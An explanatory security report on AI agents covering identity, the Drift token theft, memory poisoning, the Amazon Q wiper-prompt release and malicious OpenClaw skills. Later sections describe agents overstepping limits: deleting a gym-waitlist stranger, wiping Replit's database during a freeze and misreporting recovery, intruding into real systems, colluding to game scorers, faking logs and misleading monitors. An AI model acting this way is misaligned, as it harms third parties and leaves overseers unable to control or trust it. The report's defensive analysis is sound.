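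Elementary questions about agent identity remain undecided, though agents are already in wide use. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how a company should identify its agents, what information an identity must include, and how to issue and revoke keys. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, is still collecting comments and has not settled the project's scope, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists delegated authority and access control at scale among the field's complex long-term problems. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is also working on agents. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026)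 describes identification as a recurring theme of the task force's recent San Francisco meeting and adds that much of the discussion covered problems decades old.

Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the NIST project also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, although later stages may include them. So the project would cover the shop's support agent but not a customer's shopping agent that logs in to the shop's website. If the customer has given that agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell it from a person. NIST accepts that this is the harder problem because the shop has little or no control over the customer's agent.

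A reader who commented on the August post made the more basic objection that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. Even if the support agent had a perfect identity, a token that expires in a minute, and access to only one order, it could still tell the customer something false.

### Salesloft Drift

The Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025 is evidence against treating agent security mainly as a problem with models. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to other business systems, especially the customer database service Salesforce, to pass on what it learns. Each connection relies on OAuth tokens, which Drift held on behalf of the companies using it.

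Attackers stole those tokens and used them to enter the customers' systems. According to Kolhe, the attack affected more than 700 organisations. Google's threat intelligence team found that the main thefts from Salesforce accounts took place between 8 and 18 August. It reported that the attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys, which could give them access to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens for the Drift connection. Google later warned that the problem went beyond Salesforce and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A separate investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept source code, from March to June. They then entered Drift's cloud systems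 and stole the tokens there.

The attackers did not have to mislead the chat agent, so a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped them. They could have done the same with a product that contained no language model. But the victims were exposed because they had connected the chat agent to their business systems, so a security team that had tested only the agent's conversations would have missed this risk.

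A separate identity for the agent would not have prevented the theft either. Requests made with the tokens appeared to Salesforce to come from the Drift integration, which customers had authorised. Investigators had to use other signs, such as unfamiliar network addresses, to tell the thefts from normal traffic.

The tokens Kolhe blames, which stayed active for months after the work that needed them had ended, explain at most part of the damage. Expiry would have protected a company that had stopped using Drift, but a company still using it needed a working token, which an attacker inside Drift's systems could also take. Narrower permissions would have helped both kinds of company. A chat agent that records sales leads has no obvious need to export years of support cases, which sometimes contained passwords and keys that customers had sent to support staff. Salesforce customers could also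 have restricted the network addresses the integration could connect from, but they could not control how Salesloft stored the tokens.

### The cost of tight permissions

Developers can object that tight permissions remove the flexibility they wanted from an agent, since they could write an ordinary script if they knew in advance every system a task would involve. NIST accepts part of this objection, noting that agents in complex workflows frequently need data or tools they did not have at the start. Tight permissions can also weaken security, because an employee whose agent keeps failing may give it their own password, which is worse than giving it a moderately broad account. NIST recognises this risk with consumers and thinks the secure option must also be the easy one for them.

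The usual reply is that an agent can have broad access over a month but narrow access at any moment. The support agent may handle thousands of orders, but the harness can request access to only one or two at a time. A refused request doesn't have to end the task. Tallam describes systems that can narrow it to what the rules allow, hold it until a condition is met, or pass it to a person.

This reply is convincing for work that starts from something definite, such as a ticket or an invoice. It is weaker for an agent looking for the cause of a network failure, where nobody knows which system matters until late in the search. Giving that agent broad read access and very little write access is a reasonable compromise, but the Drift thieves did their damage by reading. Tallam proposes measuring safety and usefulness together but leaves testing on live agents to others, and so gives no estimate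 of how much legitimate work the design would block.

When a customer asks about a present that someone else bought, the shop could let an employee give the agent access to that one order for ten minutes. Each of these tickets would take staff time, and if there were many, the shop would be tempted to give the agent access to the whole database again.

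## Tools, extensions and memory supplied by others, and agents nobody registered

Drift's customers depended on Salesloft to protect their tokens. An organisation that runs agents depends on outsiders for much more. Its software supply chain is everything in its systems that comes from outside, and the channels that deliver it, such as marketplaces and automatic updates.

For ordinary software, the supply chain consists mostly of code. An agent needs code too, but its model also reads text from outside and acts on it:

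- Tool descriptions come from whoever supplies the tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a supplier can attract requests through wording alone.
- A skill file is an instruction manual, mostly in ordinary language, that tells an agent how to do a type of task.
- Remote MCP servers can change without the customer installing anything, because their operators can rewrite the tool descriptions or alter what the tools do.
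- Stored memories are the agent's own notes, but it writes them partly from material that came from outsiders.

Security teams have checked outside code for decades and have scanners that recognise known malware, but text is harder to check. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, a malicious skill can work entirely through ordinary language, with no harmful code for a scanner to find. An instruction to copy files to a remote server might come from a backup service or a thief. Xiong and Zhang (2026) add in *After the Party* that what a skill can do depends on what the host computer allows the agent to do. A reviewer who reads only the file therefore can't tell how much harm it could cause.

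### Malicious, vulnerable and changed components

A malicious component is built to do harm, while a vulnerable one contains an honest mistake that an attacker could use. In June 2026, for example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disclosed a flaw in the software underneath its coding assistant's plugins. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), if a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run.

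Statistics on agent marketplaces make sense only if vulnerable skills are distinguished from malicious ones. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills by Liu and colleagues, who found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Those vulnerabilities may be unintentional, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills were malicious.

A trusted component can also change after the security team has approved it, because its publisher alters it or an attacker takes over the publisher's account. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a financial advice skill that fetched a list of about 60 products from an outside website whenever it ran. The skill contained instructions for the agent to use the affiliate links in that list, which earned the publisher money. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time, so reviewing the installed skill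 would not have shown what it would recommend later.

A security team can refuse a malicious component and patch a vulnerable one. The six agencies recommend guarding against later changes with an approved list that names versions as well as tools, and regularly checking that those versions are still secure. But staying on an approved version delays security fixes, and it is usually impossible with a remote MCP server, because the server's operator decides which version runs. The harness could compare the server's tool descriptions with approved copies at each connection, but this would not detect a change to what a tool does if the operator left its description the same.

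### Why planted memory lasts

Suppose a customer's hostile email leads the shop's support agent to write, in the note it saves after the ticket, that the customer is entitled to free replacements. Staff may later delete the email, but the note stays, and the agent will read it as part of its own records the next time the customer writes.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, describes the process with two equations. Here *M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, τₜ is the record of everything that happened in that session, and *x*ₜ is the session's task:

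*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The first equation describes the end of a session, when an update *U* combines the old memory with the session's record. The second describes the start, when a search ρ selects stored notes that seem relevant to the task and passes them to the model as *c*ₜ. A hostile email that the agent reads in session 12 is part of τ₁₂, so its contents can enter *M*₁₂, which session 13 draws on. One piece of planted text can be enough for the attacker in *MemoryDojo*, who doesn't alter the user's requests or any later tool results.

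An assistant is also more likely to follow a planted note than the email it came from. Microsoft (2026) explained in February that an assistant treats planted instructions as its user's own preferences.

Defences that check one session at a time can miss the attack. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, applies within a single session, so an agent could read a stranger's email in one session, act on private records in the next, and comply with the rule both times. To close this gap, the harness would have to label every note written after the model had read untrusted text, and treat it as untrusted input whenever the model read it again. In June guidance on protecting memory, Microsoft (2026) similarly recommends recording each memory's source and rechecking the memory before use.

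A hypothetical case in the guidance, based on reports from outside researchers, shows why investigation is difficult. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. An investigator who looked only at the conversation in which the memory changed would find an innocent message from the user.

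Tests suggest that AI assistants are commonly vulnerable to memory poisoning. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted material led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users. These memories could influence the assistants even after the planted material was gone. Protective instructions in the prompt worked better on some models than on others. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

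Some businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft found links in email traffic from 31 companies, containing 50 different prompts that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or something similar. Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. The links also needed a click, so they are weaker evidence about attacks that need no user action.

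### The tampered release of Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that many programmers use through an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, Amazon sent users a version of the extension in which an outsider had planted instructions to wipe their computers.

The person who claimed responsibility said they submitted a proposed change to the extension's public code repository on 13 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Amazon released the tampered version, 1.84.0, four days later. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published on 23 July, traces the breach to an overly permissive access token in the system that builds the extension. The attacker used the token to add material to the repository, and the release process included that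 material automatically.

AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0. Its investigators found that the malicious code had reached users but could not run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The hacker told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that the same access could have done much more damage. AWS's account supports the second claim, because it describes nothing that would have stopped a version without the error.

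Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, according to SC Media. Probably far fewer users received version 1.84.0.

For customers, Q was a trusted component that changed after approval. A list of approved suppliers would not have helped, because the update came from Amazon through the usual channel. A company that waited a week before installing new versions would probably have avoided the compromised one. Amazon's mistake was an ordinary one, a token with too much access, and the attacker could have used that token to plant conventional malware. The new part was the attacker's instructions to the agent, which described the damage in plain language and left the agent to carry it out with its own tools.

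In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) disclosed that the attacker behind the Q incident had also taken a token for a repository of Amazon's software development tools for .NET. AWS advised customers not to automatically build code from untrusted contributors and to remove unneeded write permissions. The incident prompted the cloud security company Wiz to examine Amazon's build service, according to Wiz's *CodeBreach*. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirmed that a configuration mistake in four more Amazon repositories could have let outsiders introduce code.

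### OpenClaw and its marketplace

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, where it can run commands, change files and connect to other systems. It became very popular in early 2026. In February, VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, warned that an attack could affect the whole computer unless the owner confines the agent. Users extend OpenClaw with skills, mostly from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

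Many owners left OpenClaw reachable from the internet. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, found 40,214 exposed instances at 28,663 network addresses, according to TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, reports over 30,000, while a VentureBeat headline gave 500,000. The counts were probably made on different dates and with different definitions of an instance. Outsiders can contact an exposed instance, but an attacker would still need a flaw or a stolen password to take control of it.

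Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The number partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. Fixes were slow to reach users because OpenClaw had no central way to update or shut down all of a company's copies. VentureBeat reported that administrators had to update each copy by hand and that most had not.

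To publish a skill on the marketplace, an author needed only a skill file and a GitHub account more than a week old. On 1 February, Koi Security disclosed that it had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%. By 5 February another team, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills in this campaign, which became known as ClawHavoc, installed malware that stole passwords, keys to AI services and cryptocurrency wallet data.

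Other counts found different proportions of malicious skills. *ASTELD* reports that a broader Bitdefender scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700 skills, or roughly 8%, while Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender figure of about 17% for the first few weeks. The share depends heavily on the date, since one account could easily upload hundreds of skills. These figures don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill, and download counts are unreliable because the attackers inflated them.

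OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill, according to *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 9 February 2026). OpenClaw said it would automatically approve skills classified as harmless, keep suspicious ones available with a warning, and block downloads of malicious ones. Daily re-scans should catch some skills that change after approval, but not new content on an outside website, such as the product list for the financial advice skill. OpenClaw cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in ordinary language don't match a virus signature.

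Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered data-stealing malware. A third was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly identified it in March. The other two, including the financial advice skill, used people's agents to make money for the publisher. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

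Xiong and Zhang provide the best evidence on how well the scanning works. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, and 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment from a user, so vetting depended mostly on automated checks. ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had judged (23,702 of 61,990).

To find out which scanner was right, two experienced reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, which is a broader test than whether it was malicious. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills they flagged, VirusTotal 25%, and a scanner that checks code for known patterns 22%. The reviewers also flagged roughly 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could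 match exactly to a March archive, so these rates may not apply to the whole marketplace.

Even a correct flag often leads only to a warning. VirusTotal labelled 4,643 of the skills suspicious and 210 malicious, so under OpenClaw's rules most of the flagged skills stayed available. An organisation that allows OpenClaw would do better to keep its own short list of approved skills than to rely on the marketplace's labels.

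### How security teams find unregistered agents

An unregistered agent is one that runs in an organisation without the security team's knowledge. The person who started it usually means no harm. A shop employee might install OpenClaw on a laptop to sort invoices, or connect a web-based agent to the company calendar. Security vendors often call such agents "shadow AI", a term that also covers unapproved chatbots.

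Security teams can look for these agents in four main places, each with large gaps:

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint inventories | Agent software on laptops and servers | Agents on a supplier's servers, and on devices the company doesn't manage |
| Network records | Connections to AI services and remote MCP servers | Traffic outside the company network, and agents that use only local models and tools |
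| Grants of access to cloud services | Outside applications that employees have connected to company mail or files | Agents that use a password, an API key or a browser that is already logged in |
| Expense data | Subscriptions and charges for AI services | Free tools, personal payments and agents included in existing contracts |

Endpoint inventories are the natural place to start looking for unregistered agents because many companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. Sophos, which sells EDR, warns that it often misses containers (isolated environments for running software), short-lived virtual machines and unmanaged developer computers. Developers often run agents in those places. An inventory may also list an approved code editor but not the agent extension inside it.

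Network records can reveal an agent on a device that has no monitoring software. But encryption usually hides the content, and a connection to an AI company could come from an agent or from a person using a chatbot. Requests sent every ten seconds through the night suggest an agent. An agent that runs on its supplier's servers may connect directly to the customer's cloud services and so not appear in the office's network records.

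Security teams can best find unregistered agents by checking which applications have been granted access to company accounts. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that Sophos traces to an employee's use of Context.ai, an AI productivity tool. The employee signed up with a company Google account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. Attackers who compromised Context.ai then used its tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems. An endpoint inventory could easily have missed the tool, but the company's Google administrators could normally have seen the grant. A list of grants doesn't show which applications are agents, so someone has to look up the unfamiliar names.

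Expense data is the least direct source. A monthly charge shows that someone is paying for an AI service and who approved it, but not what the service can access. The data often arrives weeks after the agent started running. It can still reveal a purchase made outside the IT department.

A team that finds an agent has to identify its owner and decide whether it may continue. Sophos recommends a registry that lists each AI tool, agent and model with the credentials it can reach, how the organisation has confined it, and the connections it should need. The six agencies would also refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. That rule gives employees a reason to register their agents, but it doesn't stop an agent that logs in with an employee's password, because the login appears to come from a permitted user.

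### What the figures measure

Nobody has published a reliable count of unregistered agents across organisations. *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* (Palmer, 2026) describes the Sophos report as a warning that rapid adoption of AI tools is the fastest-growing source of new exposure for businesses. The report takes its main figures on agents from other companies, although Sophos is well placed to count agents itself, since it has more than 625,000 customers and sells products that monitor their devices and networks.

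BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, reported that the number of active agents inside companies rose 466.7% in a year, to almost six times the earlier number. A company that went from three agents to seventeen would have the same percentage rise. The figure counts all active agents, whether or not a security team knew about them.

Several others come from a survey by Saviynt, which sells identity management software, and Cybersecurity Insiders. In that survey, 75% of respondents had discovered unapproved AI tools, a category that can include an employee's chatbot account. The survey also found that 71% of large enterprises had agents with access to core business systems, and that only 16% governed this access effectively. The 71% figure is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's survey, in which 40% of respondents at large companies reported taking agents past the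 pilot stage. The difference may arise because some pilots already have access to real systems, or because of who chose to answer a survey about AI risk.

CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, detected more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' machines, and about 160 million separate instances of them, according to VentureBeat. These detections are more reliable than a survey as evidence that AI software is widespread, but they include applications such as ChatGPT and don't show which ones the customers' security teams had approved.

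The scans for exposed OpenClaw instances come closest to a direct count of agents, but they can't show whether a machine belongs to a hobbyist or a bank, or whether the bank's security team knows it is there. They also can't find instances behind company firewalls, and those instances may have far more access to company data than one on a hobbyist's server.

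## Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

An agent might do something nobody asked for even if the company has registered every agent, vetted every component and kept every hostile email away from its models. An uninstructed action is a significant action outside an agent's task that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Deleting a customer's record to close a ticket would be significant, because the shop would have expected the agent to ask first. The definition excludes small steps that agents routinely choose for themselves, such as opening the courier's tracking page.

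### Four explanations for a missing record

Suppose the shop lets its support agent edit the customer database, and one morning a customer's record is missing. The log shows that the agent deleted it. There are four possible explanations:

- A hostile email told the agent to delete the record. This is hijacking.
- The agent meant to delete a duplicate and picked the wrong entry, which is a plain error.
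- A manager told the agent to remove everyone who hadn't ordered for two years, forgetting that some of them had open warranty claims. The agent faithfully carried out a careless instruction.
- The agent was answering a ticket, the database refused to save its note, and it deleted the record and created a new one to get past the problem. Nobody had asked for that, so it is an uninstructed action.

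The log entry is the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, the material it had read and, if the harness kept it, the reasoning text that many models write as they work. The cases also need different remedies. Better filtering might have stopped the hostile email but would do nothing about the manager's instruction.

The last case concerns the security team as well as the developers, because the agent used a valid login to do something it should not have done. Until someone investigates, that looks just like misuse by a dishonest employee or by someone with a stolen credential.

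### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird of Melbourne asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, to book popular gym classes. The agent reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed a stranger from the top of a waiting list, which moved Bird from fourth place to third. ABC News in Australia reported the incident in August 2026, although AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates it to 30 April.

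Bird learned of the removal from the agent. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not. Nobody appears to have informed the person who lost the place, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The booking company would not discuss it, so the story rests mainly on Bird's account and the agent's messages.

Published accounts disagree about what Bird had asked for when the agent removed the stranger. Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) that the agent did so after Bird asked to be moved up the list. According to The Next Web, the agent had already removed the stranger when Bird asked whether moving up was possible. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had invited the result by asking for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. If he is right, this was a careless instruction.

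Roth's argument is weak whichever order the events happened in, because asking whether something is possible doesn't give permission to do it when it would harm a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, also judged that the user had not explicitly approved the removal. ASD (2026) called the removal an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended.

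The early bookings are harder to classify. Bird wanted classes and the agent booked them, breaking only the gym's rules. The bookings count as uninstructed only if a task includes limits on how the agent may do it, which users rarely spell out.

No investigator has published an analysis of the agent's reasoning. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ABC's report that the agent described the removal as a test of what it could do. Bird wrote that the agent was being helpful and not malicious, according to OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*.

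### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and explicitly told the agent to change nothing without permission. By his public account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

Lemkin noticed the loss and questioned the agent, which confirmed the deletion but incorrectly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

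The agent said it had panicked after seeing empty results. This is poor evidence of motive, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The freeze prohibited all changes, so running the command was outside the agent's task, even if the agent misjudged what the command would do and caused the deletion by mistake.

### Four intrusions by Claude models

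Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. They weren't told which systems were part of the exercise.

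| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's; in the most aggressive run, it copied user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
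| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems, which it treated as other competitors' targets | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two victims the company had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

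In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. On that reading, the models had followed a careless instruction to attack after being told that everything was simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this view, conceding that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

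The evidence for the revision is fairly strong, because Anthropic could replay the incidents with details changed. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the system output from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. At one decision point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, which rose to 88% when researchers added signs that the internet was real. It went outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public system stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

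Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. It touched the company's systems in about 69% of replays. That share fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct instruction from the operator.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command to quit did not work. Anthropic bears much of the responsibility for the missing limits and the open connection. But a person doing the exercise would have stopped long before publishing malicious software, so the incidents involved both badly prepared tests and actions that no one had instructed the models to take.

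### The intrusion into Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular piece of software using one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and many found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other.

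METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with an outside researcher from Redwood Research.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security records, flagged the attack based on a combination of signals. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI had an earlier warning on 4 July, when its agents' activity caused an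 outage in an internal system. The company investigated, paused some tests and wiped the messages. It restarted the tests three days later, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could pass tasks they could not complete honestly. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. They saw a risk that the scorer would check whether they had used the permitted method, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

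Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A few limited what they did, and at least one refused to take part. Another agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

METR had to use OpenAI's own models to analyse about 1,300 very long records, and warns that the models made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The counts of motives are therefore approximate, but the main conclusion is better supported because many agents stated their purpose directly.

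The definition doesn't fully fit this case, because agents that reached the message board received assignments from other agents, and 25 of the 100 gave such an assignment as a reason for joining. These agents were in a sense following instructions, but the instructions came from other agents in the same test, which had no more authority than they did. The definition does fit if the operator applies it to the whole group of agents, since nobody outside the group had told any of them to attack Hugging Face. For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary attack by an outsider.

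### How far an agent resembles an insider

Security teams already have methods for dealing with insiders, the employees and contractors who misuse their legitimate access. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) extends the idea of insider risk to agents because they can work with legitimate credentials and improvise. The comparison fits the Replit case well, since the agent had permission to change the database and a defence that only kept strangers out would not have stopped it. It fits the laboratory cases less well, since those agents began with legitimate access to a test environment but entered their victims' systems as intruders.

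Insider-threat programmes limit what each person can access and watch for unusual behaviour, such as an accountant suddenly downloading engineering files. Both methods also work for agents. If a support agent that has only ever read orders suddenly deletes one, the security team can stop it without first deciding whether someone hijacked it. Watching for unusual behaviour is less reliable with a general office assistant, whose normal work may change completely from one request to the next.

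Comparing an agent to an employee is misleading about motive. An investigator may look for an employee's grievance, debts or plans to join a competitor, which tend to last, but a model's behaviour can change within minutes depending on its context. Reminding Mythos 5 of the limits of its task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of short replays from the same point. One instance of good conduct is therefore weak grounds for trusting an agent, and the prospect of dismissal or prosecution won't deter it.

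Organisations also rely on employees to check one another. A company may require two people to approve a large payment because both are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way, but two agents running on the same model may share the same fault. At Hugging Face, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, most of them within hours. One agent vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering, and the other obeyed. This check stopped one tactic, but both agents were probably taking part in the wider intrusion, which continued.

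Agents can also act before people have time to intervene. An employee copying data from several internal systems might take weeks, giving colleagues time to notice. Bird's agent had removed the stranger before he could object. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

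In some ways an agent is easier to investigate than a person. Bird's agent reported its own conduct, and Anthropic could rerun its models from the moment before a bad decision to find out what would have changed it, which no employer can do with an employee. But the records need protection. METR found that about 7% of the agents it studied had faked entries in the record of their own actions, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's written reasoning would have led one of its monitoring systems to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

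### What the laboratory cases mean for an office

The Claude and Hugging Face incidents happened under conditions that few workplaces would reproduce. The developers had asked very capable models to break into computers, switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, and let them run for many hours or days. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. It is judging its own product, but its reasoning is sensible, because an agent doing a routine task such as finding a customer's order has little reason to scan the internet.

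Newer models also do better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A rate of 30% is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

The situation the agents were in does carry over. They had a task they could not complete, access to something that might help, and no clear limit or no working way to give up. Office agents often face a milder version of this. A support agent may have to close a ticket that needs a refund it cannot issue, and if it can edit the order, it may do so to make the ticket look resolved. The gym and Replit cases involved products anyone could use, and neither user had asked for an attack.

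Operators can make this less likely with little effort. When Anthropic's researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every replay within four steps of losing its target. The shop could let its agent mark a ticket as impossible and pass it to staff, and judge the agent by more than the number of tickets it closes. Clear limits in the instructions also help. Graham Barlow, a technology journalist quoted by The Next Web, now tells every agent to use only the options available to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. But the effect of reminders on Mythos 5 faded within a few steps, so an agent on a long task may need limits that software enforces.

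In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for Sophos, McKerchar similarly treats the laboratory incidents as containment failures that long-established security practices could prevent. This argument is persuasive for the Claude cases, where closing the internet connection would have prevented the harm. It is harder to apply to an office agent, which often needs its connections to do its job. The Replit agent, however, could have done its development work without access to the live database.

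These incidents don't show how often office agents exceed their instructions. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious as the four, but it began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that deleted the wrong database without leaving the system it worked in.

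## Are agents a new attack surface or an old one enlarged?

A security team could treat an AI agent as one more business application, and test and monitor it like the others. The case for treating agents separately has four premises:

1. Any text an agent reads can steer it.
2. The agent acts with real authority.
3. It chooses its actions while it runs, so nobody can list them in advance.
4. Existing security tools record what happened but not why.

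The conclusion is that agents need their own assessment and monitoring. The first two premises explain how a stranger's email can lead to a database query, and the last two explain why code review and ordinary log rules might miss it.

All four are also true of a new employee at the shop, who reads strangers' emails, can issue refunds, improvises, and leaves no record of their reasons in the database log. On balance, this comparison supports treating agents as more than one more application, because companies already manage the risk from employees separately, by training them, setting approval limits and running insider-threat programmes.

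### How well the premises hold up

Any text might steer an agent unless something outside the model prevents it. The claim that any text can steer an agent is too strong, because models ignore many planted instructions, and in the two-model design that David C favours, a hostile email can't add a step to the plan. But nobody can show in advance which text a model will ignore. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a long-established standard for access checks, under which a check must be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering, and simple enough to verify. A rule written in an agent's instructions fails all three requirements, because the model may not follow it, hostile text arrives in the same input and can override it, and nobody can inspect the model closely enough to predict the result. A check outside the model can meet the standard, but only for the routes it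 covers.

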